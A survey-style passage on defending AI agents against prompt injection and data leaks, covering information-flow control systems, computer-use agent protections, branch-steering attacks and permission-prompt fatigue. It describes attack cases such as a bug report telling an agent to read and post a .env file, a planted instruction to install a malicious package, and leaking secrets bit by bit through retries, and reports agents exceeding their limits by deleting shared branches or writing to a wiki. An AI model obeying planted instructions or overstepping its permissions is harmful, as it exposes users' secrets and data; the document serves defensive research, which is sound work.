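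d₁ =ₗ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂)

This rules out copying a secret into a public place, but the assistant's choice of steps can still leak information. For example, an assistant might post "good morning" in a public channel if the user's bank balance is above €10,000, and post nothing otherwise. The message contains no secret, but anyone who knows the rule can tell whether the balance is above that amount. The guarantee also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

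Non-interference, a stronger property than explicit secrecy, covers leaks through an assistant's choice of steps. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because it would in effect stop an assistant from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret. They note that web browsers and a well-known privacy monitor for Android also enforce only explicit secrecy.

A leak of one bit may not matter, but leaks can add up. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, enough to reveal a six-digit balance exactly. Garby and colleagues describe how this could happen in CaMeL, which can try again when a policy blocks one of its programs. Whether the policy blocks a program may depend on a secret, and nothing tracks the information that escapes through the retries, so an attacker who controls a series of attempts could recover the whole secret one bit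 at a time.

Garby and colleagues propose an alternative, LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They proved a form of non-interference for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and checked the proof by computer. A program may still leak information through whether it finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on their agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies switched off, and switching them on halved CaMeL's score. The banking tasks are only one part of AgentDojo, but the results suggest that a stronger guarantee doesn't have to make an assistant less useful.

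### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, averaging five runs. They mainly used GPT-4o, from 2024, in both roles. After they removed cases that AgentDojo had misclassified, 152 attacks had succeeded against a basic planner with no protection. Hiding untrusted text in variables, without any policies, reduced this to 21. Those attacks still succeeded because the planner sometimes inspected a variable and then followed the instructions in it. With the policies on, no attacks succeeded against any planner.

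The labels were close to ideal for this test. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. For example, if one attack was in the body of an email, the bodies of all emails were untrusted. Nobody labelling data on a real computer would know in advance where the attacks will be.

This table gives the share of tasks completed with no attacker present:

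| Part of AgentDojo | Basic planner, no policies | Basic planner with policies | FIDES with policies | FIDES with policies, using o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 54.3% |

The basic planner with policies completed only a fifth of the Slack tasks, because reading almost anything tainted the conversation and prevented it from acting afterwards. FIDES recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel. In travel, the basic planner lost nothing because the policies allowed most of the necessary tools even in a tainted conversation, while GPT-4o often made mistakes with FIDES's variables.

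On average, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's under the same policies. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model also from 2024, it was 16 points higher. But a user choosing between FIDES and no protection would care more about the first column. With policies, FIDES's completion rate was about 34 points lower than an unprotected planner's when both used GPT-4o, and 23 points lower when both used o1.

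A better model can recover only some of that. About 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks are data-dependent, and many of them ask the assistant to read a file and do what it says. FIDES is supposed to refuse these tasks unless they are approved. With o1, its banking and Slack scores were already close to the share of tasks that are data-independent.

Some of the successes were luck. In one banking task, the user asks the assistant to change the password if there has been a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were in variables, so the planner saw only amounts and dates. It decided a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo counted the task as complete, and the conversation was still trusted because the planner had never read the descriptions.

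### Newer models and a planner that knows the rules

FIDES was limited partly because its planner wasn't given the policies. The planner might inspect an email unnecessarily and then be unable to act. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a planner built on top of FIDES to fix this. Prudentia's planner is given its own label and the policy for each tool. Before inspecting a variable, it has to explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards.

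Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to flow control. Real agents often ask the user before every consequential action. The tests compared a protected agent that could never ask with an unprotected one that could do whatever it liked. They therefore let all the agents ask for approval, assumed that the user would agree to harmless requests, and counted how often each agent had to ask. With GPT-5, the results on AgentDojo were as follows:

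| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels and policies | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

On these figures, an agent can follow the policies without the user's help and complete as many tasks as an unprotected agent that asks before every consequential action. Matching that performance depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, while FIDES completed 50.3%. Prudentia also needs more computation, and the average office task with GPT-4o cost 3.9 cents, compared with 1.7 cents for FIDES.

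Many of the saved approvals come from endorsement. Suppose an email lists ten things to do, each requiring a consequential action. If the planner reads the email without the user's endorsement, the user has to approve all ten actions. Prudentia can instead show the user the email first. If the user endorses it, the planner reads it as trusted text and carries out all ten without asking again. But the endorsement covers everything in the email, so if an attacker has added an eleventh item and the user misses it, the planner will carry that out too, whereas separate approvals would give the user another chance to notice it.

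Kolluri and colleagues don't offer the equivalent for secrecy, which would be to declassify a whole document. Whether it is right to reveal private information usually depends on who will receive it and why, so they have the user approve each message.

### Who attaches the labels

The guarantees hold only if the labels are right. Some labels are easy to supply. For example, the permitted readers of an email can be its sender and recipients, though someone may since have shared it more widely. Microsoft has worked with GitHub to have GitHub's tool server label the data it returns. The server labels files and bug reports from public projects as public and untrusted, and those from private projects as secret and trusted. That is a sensible default, but if an employee pasted a customer's email into a private project, any instructions in the email would be treated as trusted.

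FIDES itself has been available to developers since May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced it as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. In the article's example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub. A stranger's report tells it to read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and to post the contents as a comment. The labels change at each step:

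1. The agent reads the report, and the conversation becomes untrusted and public.
2. The model falls for the instruction and reads `.env`. The toolkit allows this, and the conversation becomes untrusted and private.
3. The model tries to post a comment. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the toolkit blocks the call or asks the user.

If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, the toolkit treats them as trusted and public. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access by default, and the mistake would be hard to notice because everything would keep working. Microsoft lists this default among the feature's limitations and has asked developers whether unlabelled data should count as untrusted. GitHub's Copilot command-line tool also has experimental support for labels, but so far only for some tools on GitHub's own server.

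### Flow control on the command line

Labels are harder to apply when an assistant types commands than when it uses a tool such as "send email", which does one thing that software can check in advance. A command may start other programs, open hundreds of files and contact several websites, and its text may not show any of this. Flowsh, which Kim and colleagues presented in November 2026, therefore monitors what a command does while it runs.

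Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox. A monitor in the Linux kernel records every file the command opens, and all network traffic goes through a proxy that records every site it contacts. The command's label is the join of everything that could have influenced it:

ℓ(command) = ℓ(conversation) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(files opened) ⊔ ℓ(sites contacted)

If the monitor misses a file, Flowsh assumes that the command could have read anything and gives it the most restrictive label.

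Flowsh can undo file changes but not network requests, so it handles them differently. It holds all of a command's file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes. If the policy allows every change, Flowsh applies them. Otherwise, the user accepts or rejects them together, since applying only some could leave the files inconsistent. Flowsh has to check network requests before they leave the computer. If the policy blocks a request, the assistant can ask the user for permission and run the command again.

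Even a request that only reads a web page counts as sending data. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents allowed only to read the web wrote to a public wiki.

Flowsh also stores a label with each file the command creates or changes, so text saved from a web page is still untrusted in later tasks. This is another way to deal with the stored injections that DualView targets.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the assistant to find published work related to a private project and compare the two. One downloaded paper contains an instruction to install a package called `acme-compare` and run it on the project's design document. The download is untrusted, so reading it taints the conversation. Installing the package would change a protected folder, and Flowsh asks the user before allowing it. If the package did run, it would read the secret design document, and Flowsh would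 stop it from sending anything to the attacker's server. The assistant can search, download and read without asking.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 everyday tasks, such as planning a week or fixing a reported bug, and on 19 attacks based on them. They ran each test three times. They assumed that once planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists injection. They compared Flowsh with three sandboxes and with a simpler form of flow control, which asks before every command.

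| Protection | Tasks completed with a perfect approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed with no approver | Attacks that succeeded with no approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox, based on Claude Code's settings | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox, no changes to files | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Simple flow control | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
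| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

On the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, Flowsh needed 0.4 approvals per completed task, compared with 9.7 for the lax sandbox, but it completed 67.8% of tasks against the sandbox's 77.5%. When an approver was available, 45 attacks reached the model, and in 39 of them Flowsh's first approval request concerned the attack itself. However, the approver in these tests always recognised an attack and never refused a harmless request. Kim and colleagues haven't yet tested whether Flowsh's prompts help real people decide correctly.

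With no approver, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data, but only 6 of the 27 that needed both untrusted and private data. With the perfect approver, it completed 21 of those 27. An assistant that works with someone's email will need both untrusted and private data most of the time.

The attacks tested all tried to change protected files, such as scripts that run automatically, or to send private data out. Flowsh's policy lets a command with an untrusted label change ordinary files in the folder where the assistant is working, so a planted instruction to delete the user's project would probably succeed without prompting the user. The tests didn't include such an attack.

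Each command takes 0.4 to 1 second in Flowsh, compared with less than a tenth of a second in the lax sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer. Flowsh also stops every program that a command has started as soon as the command ends, so the assistant can't leave a server running in the background. This restriction caused 21 of the 86 failures on Terminal-Bench. Flowsh's labels for websites are also coarse, so everything from GitHub gets the same label, whether it comes from the user's employer or a stranger.

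## Whether these designs work when the assistant uses the screen

Most of the designs so far assume that the assistant calls tools with names like "send email". A computer-use agent instead looks at the screen, chooses where to click or what to type, and then looks again. It can work with almost any program, but it is harder to protect because ordinary software can't easily determine what a click will do. The agent also looks at the screen before every step, so it keeps reading whatever strangers have put there. This seems to rule out a planner that never sees untrusted content.

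Some researchers have the planner work without seeing the screen, some show it a screen with the untrusted parts hidden, and others ignore the clicks and check what the computer sends out as a result.

### Why a click is hard to check

A click at the point (246, 1023) might open a preview, delete a message or pay a bill, depending on what the screen shows there. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *ceLLMate* that a rule allowing clicks only at that point would make no sense, because its effect would change with the website and screen size.

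Banning a particular route doesn't help much either. Meng and colleagues considered stopping a browser agent from opening the discussion site Hacker News directly, but in their trials the agent could still reach it by searching for it and clicking the result.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to missing layers. On a conventional computer, the operating system decides which folders a browser can write to, and the browser decides which cookies each website receives. Each layer enforces the rules it has enough information to apply. An agent turns a general request into low-level actions, with no layer in between where "don't delete my email" has a clear meaning.

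The screen can also change after an agent looks at it and before the agent acts. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average gap of 6.5 seconds and recommends checking the screen again just before each click.

### Planning without seeing the screen

CaMeL's planner writes a whole program before the assistant reads anything untrusted. To use a screen, it would have to do this without knowing which windows are open or where the buttons are. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is possible for many tasks. Screens vary widely, but the situations that matter at each step are fairly predictable, so a planner can write instructions for each one in advance. For example, a browser is either open or closed, and a website may or may not show a cookie notice.

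Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, has a planner that sees only the user's request, and a quarantined vision model that looks at the screen and answers the plan's questions. An interpreter runs the plan, which repeats three steps:

1. **Observe**: The vision model describes the screen or finds something on it.
2. **Verify**: A quarantined model compares the description with a prediction in the plan, such as "a mail program is open".
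3. **Act**: The interpreter follows the branch for that answer, then clicks or types.

For the last part of the errand for Bob, a much simplified plan might look like this (leaving out the attachment):

```
screen = describe_screen("Which program is open?")
if verify(screen, "A mail program is open") != OK:
    click(find("the mail program's icon"))

click(find("the button that starts a new message"))
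click(find("the box for the recipient's address"))
type_text(address)

screen = describe_screen("What is in the recipient box?")
if verify(screen, "The box contains an email address") == OK:
    click(find("the Send button"))
else:
    stop()
```

As in the dual-model pattern, a planted instruction to search the mailbox has no effect, but a false address for Bob gets through. CaMeL's policies might have blocked the false address, but Foerster and colleagues left them out because the policies depend on knowing what each tool does.

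Real plans are far longer, averaging 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps are fallbacks that don't run, but they are still worth having. On a set of 60 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA completed 58% within three tries, while an earlier version without the verification step or the detailed planning guidance completed 18%.

### What the 57% measures

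Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld. This figure is the share of tasks CaMeL-NOVA solved among those the unprotected model had already solved, not an ordinary OSWorld score. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 109 of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically, with one try at each task and at most 15 steps. The researchers then ran CaMeL-NOVA on only those 109 tasks, with Claude as the vision model. It solved 62 (57%) within five tries, but only 31 (28%) on the first try.

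They chose the task sets for two smaller vision models in the same way:

| Vision model in CaMeL-NOVA | Tasks | Solved on the first try | Solved within several tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The 109 it had solved alone | 28.4% | 56.9% (five tries) |
| OpenCUA-32B | The 76 it had solved alone | 28.9% | 63.2% (five tries) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | The 60 it had solved alone | 41.7% | 65.0% (five tries) |
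| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | All 339 | 15.0% | 22.7% (three tries) |

The first-try figures are the better guide to everyday use. A task counts as a success within five tries if any of them passes OSWorld's scoring script. A user has no such script to identify the successful try, and can't take back any emails sent during failed ones.

Foerster and colleagues also report that CaMeL-NOVA improved the performance of small models by up to 19%, but they compare three tries with protection to one try without it. With one try each, UI-TARS solved 17.7% of the 339 tasks alone and 15.0% within CaMeL-NOVA, even though the protected version used a much stronger model for planning.

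The unprotected scores have since risen a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 38% under the 15-step limit, and its published score with 50 steps was 58%. Claude Fable 5 reached its 86% with up to 100 steps, and Yutori lists the best complete system at 90%. A stronger planner would probably improve CaMeL-NOVA too. Of 17 tasks, it solved 12 with GPT-5 as the planner and 4 with the weakest of nine planners. Changing the vision model made little difference. Longer tasks, such as those in OSWorld 2.0, may be a bigger obstacle, because a planner that can't see the screen would have to anticipate far more situations. Even with the screen in view, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 fully completes only 32% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, according to Steel.dev.

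### Adapting FIDES to the screen

Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES, whose planner chooses one action at a time. FIDES normally hides the result of every check in a variable, so the planner couldn't tell whether the mail program had opened. The adapted version, Fides-NOVA, gives the planner the yes-or-no answers. Because these small leaks of information add up, the researchers limited how many calls the planner could make and how often it could reuse one variable.

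On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, Fides-NOVA solved 67% within five tries, about the same as CaMeL-NOVA, but only 33% on the first try. It also used far more tokens, because it resends the whole history to the planner at every step. In a test on 17 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and Fides-NOVA used 29.6 times as many. CaMeL-NOVA cost about $5 and Fides-NOVA about $76, not counting the vision model, which ran locally.

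### Branch steering

In the plan for Bob's email, the vision model's answers determine which branch the interpreter follows and where each click lands. An attacker can't add a line to the plan, but can put something on the screen that makes the vision model answer wrongly. For example, an advertisement might look like an ordinary part of a web page, so the agent clicks it and opens the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because it pushes the agent down a branch that the plan already contains.

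They tried two checks against it. The first compared the vision model's answer with the underlying structure of the page, and the second added an independent vision model. Neither was reliable. The first check flagged one attack in six of ten runs, and the combined checks flagged a more advanced version of that attack in five of ten. The first check alone and the combined checks each wrongly flagged three of eight harmless browser tasks. Another attack got past the combined checks. Running both checks raised token use to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent.

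How much damage an attacker can do depends on the plan. One false answer is enough to send the browser to the wrong website, but stealing money requires at least two mutually consistent false answers and a plan that already includes a payment. The choice of branch can also leak a secret, as the choice of actions can in FIDES. In Dongol's example, a plan sends someone a "1" in one branch and a "0" in the other. An attacker who controls the answer that selects the branch can make that answer depend on the secret, and the data tags won't show the dependence.

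Later tests suggest that isolating the planner gives almost no protection against this kind of attack. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) introduces STEER-Bench, a benchmark for such attacks. The attacks succeeded in 65 of 74 cases against CaMeL-NOVA and 67 of 74 against an ordinary agent.

An attack can succeed even when the agent stays on the right branch. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) asked CaMeL-NOVA to upvote a post on a discussion site. Misleading content on the page caused the vision model to return the wrong location, and in four of five runs the agent downvoted a different post.

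### Hiding the untrusted parts of the screen

Choudhary and colleagues let the planner look at the screen before every step, but first cover anything that outsiders could have written. In their main example, a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field, and the review contains an instruction to put it in the Title field instead. Their system, Secure-CUA, handles the step like this:

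1. Software covers the review with a labelled placeholder.
2. The planner looks at the covered screen and writes a short program for the next action: get the text behind the placeholder and type it into Description.
3. An isolated model reads the review and returns the text, which the planner never sees.
4. Another model finds the Description field, also on the covered screen.
5. Software clicks on the field and inserts the text.

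The planted instruction ends up in the Description field as part of the review. It can't change where the text goes, because neither the planner nor the model that finds the field reads it.

Choudhary and colleagues tested Secure-CUA on 400 tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of websites such as an online shop and GitLab. Secure-CUA completed an average of 53.6% of the tasks across three recent models, compared with 55.1% for an unprotected agent and 13.2% for CaMeL-NOVA. Secure-CUA used 10% more tokens than the unprotected agent and took about three times as long.

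The result is strong evidence that most of CaMeL-NOVA's lost utility comes from planning without seeing the screen, and that hiding only the untrusted content avoids most of the loss. But the large-scale test included no attacks. Secure-CUA's security rests on a proof, which assumes that software hides everything an attacker could control. The researchers wrote the rules for what to hide by hand for four websites, and an operating-system assistant would need such rules for every program on the computer.

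*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar design called UCM. Its agent can ask about hidden content, but the answer has to be a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. As with the restricted answers in FIDES, a false value can still get through. Because UCM allows no free text, its agent couldn't copy the review.

### Checking web requests instead of clicks

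Meng and colleagues' system, ceLLMate, doesn't try to interpret clicks. When an agent clicks "Place order" on a shopping site, the browser sends the site a request, and that request has the same meaning whichever button or keystroke triggered it. CeLLMate checks the request in four steps:

1. The website publishes an "agent sitemap", which lists its important requests and gives each a name. On Amazon, for example, a request to a certain checkout address means "PlaceOrder".
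2. The site's developers, or someone else the user trusts, write a set of possible rules, such as "allow purchases up to a chosen amount".
3. A model reads the user's request and the list of rules, without seeing any web content. It picks the fewest rules that will do the job and fills in details such as a $50 limit, and the user confirms them.
4. A browser extension checks every request and blocks those that the rules don't allow.

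A limit on each purchase would still let an agent place two $49 orders, so a rule can also limit how many times the agent takes an action.

Three models each chose exactly the right rules for at least 94% of tasks in every category. In one mistake, a model confused a wish list with a shopping basket. To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that the attacker had complete control of the agent. They scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, including deleting projects and stealing access tokens, and ceLLMate blocked them all. ceLLMate made page loading 7% to 15% slower.

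All 12 attacks needed actions that the rules prohibited, so the test is weak evidence about attacks that misuse permitted ones. If an agent may comment on a GitLab issue, ceLLMate won't detect a password in the comment. It also doesn't check WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates. Websites would have to publish the sitemaps, a task that Meng and colleagues compare to writing documentation for programmers.

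Zingrillo and colleagues combine this approach with blind planning. In their system, COBRA, the planner also specifies which websites, operations and values each branch may use. Software then checks outgoing web requests and calls to MCP tools (the kind that Windows calls agent connectors) against the limits for the current branch. An attacker may still push the agent into the wrong branch, but the agent can then do only what that branch's limits allow. None of STEER-Bench's 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, and it blocked legitimate actions in only 4 of 138 runs without an attack.

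COBRA also has a safeguard against the false address for Bob. If the request lacks an important detail and the plan has no trustworthy source for it, COBRA prompts the user, as it did in 20 of 22 such cases. In a further test, it completed 10 of 11 tasks when the user supplied the missing value. When the user told it to use a stored record instead, it completed none, although no attack succeeded either. So a user who could type in Bob's address would probably be safe, but one who had it only in the notes might not get the email sent.

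COBRA's protection depends heavily on sitemaps. Without one, COBRA can restrict which websites the agent contacts but not what the agent does on them. In a test on copies of GitLab and Reddit, all 14 attacks that stayed on the same site succeeded without sitemaps. With sitemaps, COBRA blocked all 14, as well as 5 attacks that involved other sites.

COBRA also completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. On 361 desktop and web tasks, with up to five tries each, an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51%, and COBRA completed 39%. This is a fairer comparison than the 57% for CaMeL-NOVA because both agents used the same model and had the same number of tries.

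For an operating-system assistant, COBRA's biggest gap is that it checks only web requests and MCP calls. A mail program may send messages by another protocol, and a word processor writes straight to the disk. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA would check neither action, and that desktop programs have no common format for describing what they are about to do.

### Flow control for browser agents

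*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies information-flow control to the browser. A single web page can mix a shop's own text, a stranger's review and the last digits of the user's card number, and only the shop knows which is which. The user therefore keeps a list of trusted websites, and those sites label each part of their pages as trustworthy or untrustworthy and specify which websites may receive it. SPIDES treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public.

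SPIDES hides content in variables, as FIDES does. It assumes that any click on a trusted site might buy or delete something, because the user may be logged in there, and doesn't try to work out what the click will do. If untrusted data could have influenced the click, it asks for approval. On other sites, where it assumes the user has no account, it checks only whether the agent might be leaking private data.

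Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES with five recent models on 28 linked websites they had built and labelled. They generally assumed that once planted text reached a model, the attacker controlled what it did next. SPIDES stopped all 56 attacks and completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. It asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. UCM let 5% to 7% of attacks through, and all of those attacks used false data.

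With GPT-5.6 Sol, SPIDES completed about 86% of tasks, compared with 91% for an unprotected agent. With Claude Opus 5.5, it completed about 67%, compared with 58% for the unprotected agent. The model's safety filters had blocked work on some documents containing passwords, and SPIDES avoided some of these blocks by hiding the contents. SPIDES roughly doubled the estimated cost per task, to between $0.37 and $1.42.

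Zverev and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, SOPGuard. Browsers have long followed a same-origin policy, which restricts how code from one website can interact with another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) introduced SOPGuard to apply this restriction to agents, and it adds only 2% to 6% to running time. But 53% to 73% of the attacks in Zverev and colleagues' test still succeeded against it. An agent can do plenty of harm within a single website, for example by posting private account details in a public comment.

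SPIDES has a weaker version of the same problem because its secrecy labels name websites, not people. If Bob and the attacker can both be emailed through the same webmail site, SPIDES can't distinguish an email to one from an email to the other. The agents in these tests read a text description of each page rather than an image, and every label was correct. Real websites would have to add the labels and keep them up to date.

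### Typed actions or clicks

When an application declares a typed action for the job, such as an App Intent, an AppFunction or an MCP tool, the assistant should generally use it. Typed actions are easier to check than clicks, and they also make planning easier, as the difference between 5 and 41 tool calls suggests.

A typed action gives little protection if the assistant can still do the same thing by clicking. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can often make the same change through the screen, a typed command or a tool, so a policy written for one interface may not cover the others. STEER-Bench includes 72 attacks that move an operation between the web and an MCP tool. All of them succeeded when COBRA didn't apply the same limits to both interfaces, and none succeeded when it did. An assistant with a restricted "send message" action therefore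 shouldn't also be allowed to operate the whole mail program.

A typed action can also differ from what the tool actually does. In a test of malicious MCP tools, COBRA blocked all 1,210 attacks that changed which tool the agent called or the values it passed. In another 13 cases, the call looked normal, but the server did something harmful that the call didn't show.

The main obstacle is still that few programs offer typed actions. Meng and colleagues doubt that most websites will offer them soon, and point out that it took about two decades for a majority of sites to adopt encrypted connections. Site owners may also have reasons to refuse, such as advertising income that depends on human visitors.

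A mix of typed actions and clicking is probably best for now. Relatively few actions involve sending, paying or deleting, but they cause most of the damage. Developers could offer typed actions for these first, and the operating system could stop the assistant from doing them any other way. The assistant could still click for work such as turning a designer's sketch into an animation, in a program that has no access to the user's mail and only a copy of the files.

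## Which actions to allow, who decides, and the burden on users

An operating system can make the assistant use typed actions for sending, paying and deleting, but every design so far still depends on someone writing rules for which actions the assistant may take on its own, which need approval and which it may never take. A kernel or policy checker enforces these rules reliably whether or not they are good. Rules that are too loose let attacks through, while overly strict ones produce so many prompts that people stop reading them.

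### Sorting actions by the harm they can do

A sensible first question is whether the user can undo an action. If the assistant puts a file in the wrong folder, the user can move it back, so asking first gains little. Asking is more useful before sending an email, which nobody can take back. But some harmful actions leave nothing to undo. For example, reading a password changes nothing on the computer but may give an attacker access to a whole account.

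A scale based only on what an action can change therefore misses some dangers. Parkinson and colleagues, for example, give reading a login code the same basic weight on their scale as reading a recipe, because they handle secrecy separately.

The table below sorts eight common actions and suggests a default for each. The last column gives the nearest rule in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026. Claude Code is a coding agent, so some of the matches are only approximate.

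| Action | Can the user undo it? | What it can disclose | Sensible default | Nearest rule in Claude Code's auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an ordinary file | Nothing to undo | Nothing until the assistant passes it on | Automatic, in folders the task needs | Allowed without review |
| Drafting or editing | Yes, if earlier versions exist | Nothing until someone sends it | Automatic | Allowed without review inside the project |
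| Sending or publishing | No | The whole message and its attachments | Ask if the recipient is new or the contents are private | Blocks sending internal data outside |
| Buying | Sometimes, with a refund | Payment details | Ask, showing the payee and amount | None among the published examples |
| Deleting | Only from a recycle bin or backup | Nothing | Ask if the deletion is permanent | Blocks irreversible or mass deletion |
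| Installing software | Only partly, as the program may already have run | Anything the program can reach | Ask, and allow only trusted sources | Allows packages the project already lists |
| Changing security settings | Yes, but an attacker may have used the gap | Anything the setting protected | Never | Blocks disabling logs or changing its own permissions |
| Reading login codes | No | Access to an account | Never | Blocks searching for usable credentials |

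A complete ban on reading login codes would block some legitimate tasks, such as the registration in AgentSentry's test, which needed a code from an email. Ordinary software could instead copy the code into the form without showing it to the model.

Whether to allow an action depends on the user's request as well as the type of action. In two cases from Anthropic's incident log, users asked for a deletion, but probably not the one the agent attempted. One user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a project. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

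An action that looks harmless can also be harmful because of earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt about this step alone doesn't reveal the problem.

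Companies' products don't follow any common classification of actions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that ChatGPT handled permissions very differently depending on the mode. In chat mode, it asked for approval of every action that had a permission attached, and users could not approve actions in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT operates a remote browser, Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions, and it opened Gmail without asking.

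### Counting a day's prompts

Suppose someone gives an assistant five jobs in a day. The numbers of actions here are assumptions, chosen to be modest:

| Job | Reads | Reversible changes | Messages sent | Purchases | Permanent deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send Bob the document | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer six emails | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sort 20 downloads into folders | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
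| Book a train and add it to the calendar | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clear out an old project | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 27 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

A strict rule might require approval for everything except reading, which would produce 27 + 7 + 1 + 3 = 38 prompts. This rule resembles Claude Code's original default, which required approval for every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

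A looser rule might require approval only for purchases, permanent deletions and messages to new recipients. If Bob and one of the six correspondents are new, and the assistant lists all three deletions in one prompt, the user would see four prompts: two for messages to new recipients, one for the deletions and one for the purchase.

In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds to answer an ordinary prompt and 33 seconds to answer a fuller one that explained the consequences. At those speeds, users would spend about ten minutes a day answering ordinary prompts under the strict rule, but just over two minutes under the looser rule, even with the fuller prompts.

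An attacker could do more under the looser rule, because the assistant could make any of the 27 reversible changes and send five of the messages without asking. A planted instruction might make it alter a figure in a document, or attach a private file to a message for a colleague. But the user would be shown the false address for Bob under both rules, and is more likely to read that prompt when it is one of four than when it is one of 38.

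### Asking the user at each step

The best argument for asking the user to approve each action is that the user often knows things no rule records, such as whether a contact has changed jobs. The details of the action are also known by then, so nobody has to guess in advance which permissions future tasks will need.

Phones were an early test of permission prompts. Android originally listed an application's permissions when the user installed it. Hossain and colleagues, citing a 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and others, note that few people paid attention to these screens or understood them. Phones now mostly ask when an application first tries to access something, such as the user's location. That suits an application that needs only a few permissions, but an assistant may need several pieces of data for a single request.

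Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts in March 2026 and 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures don't prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably safe and a careful user would have approved those too.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, such a large drop is good evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency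 to stop paying attention after many prompts.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. About half of active command-line users had created a rule that allowed some shell commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information, for example because it showed the command `python3 setup.py` but not what the script would do.

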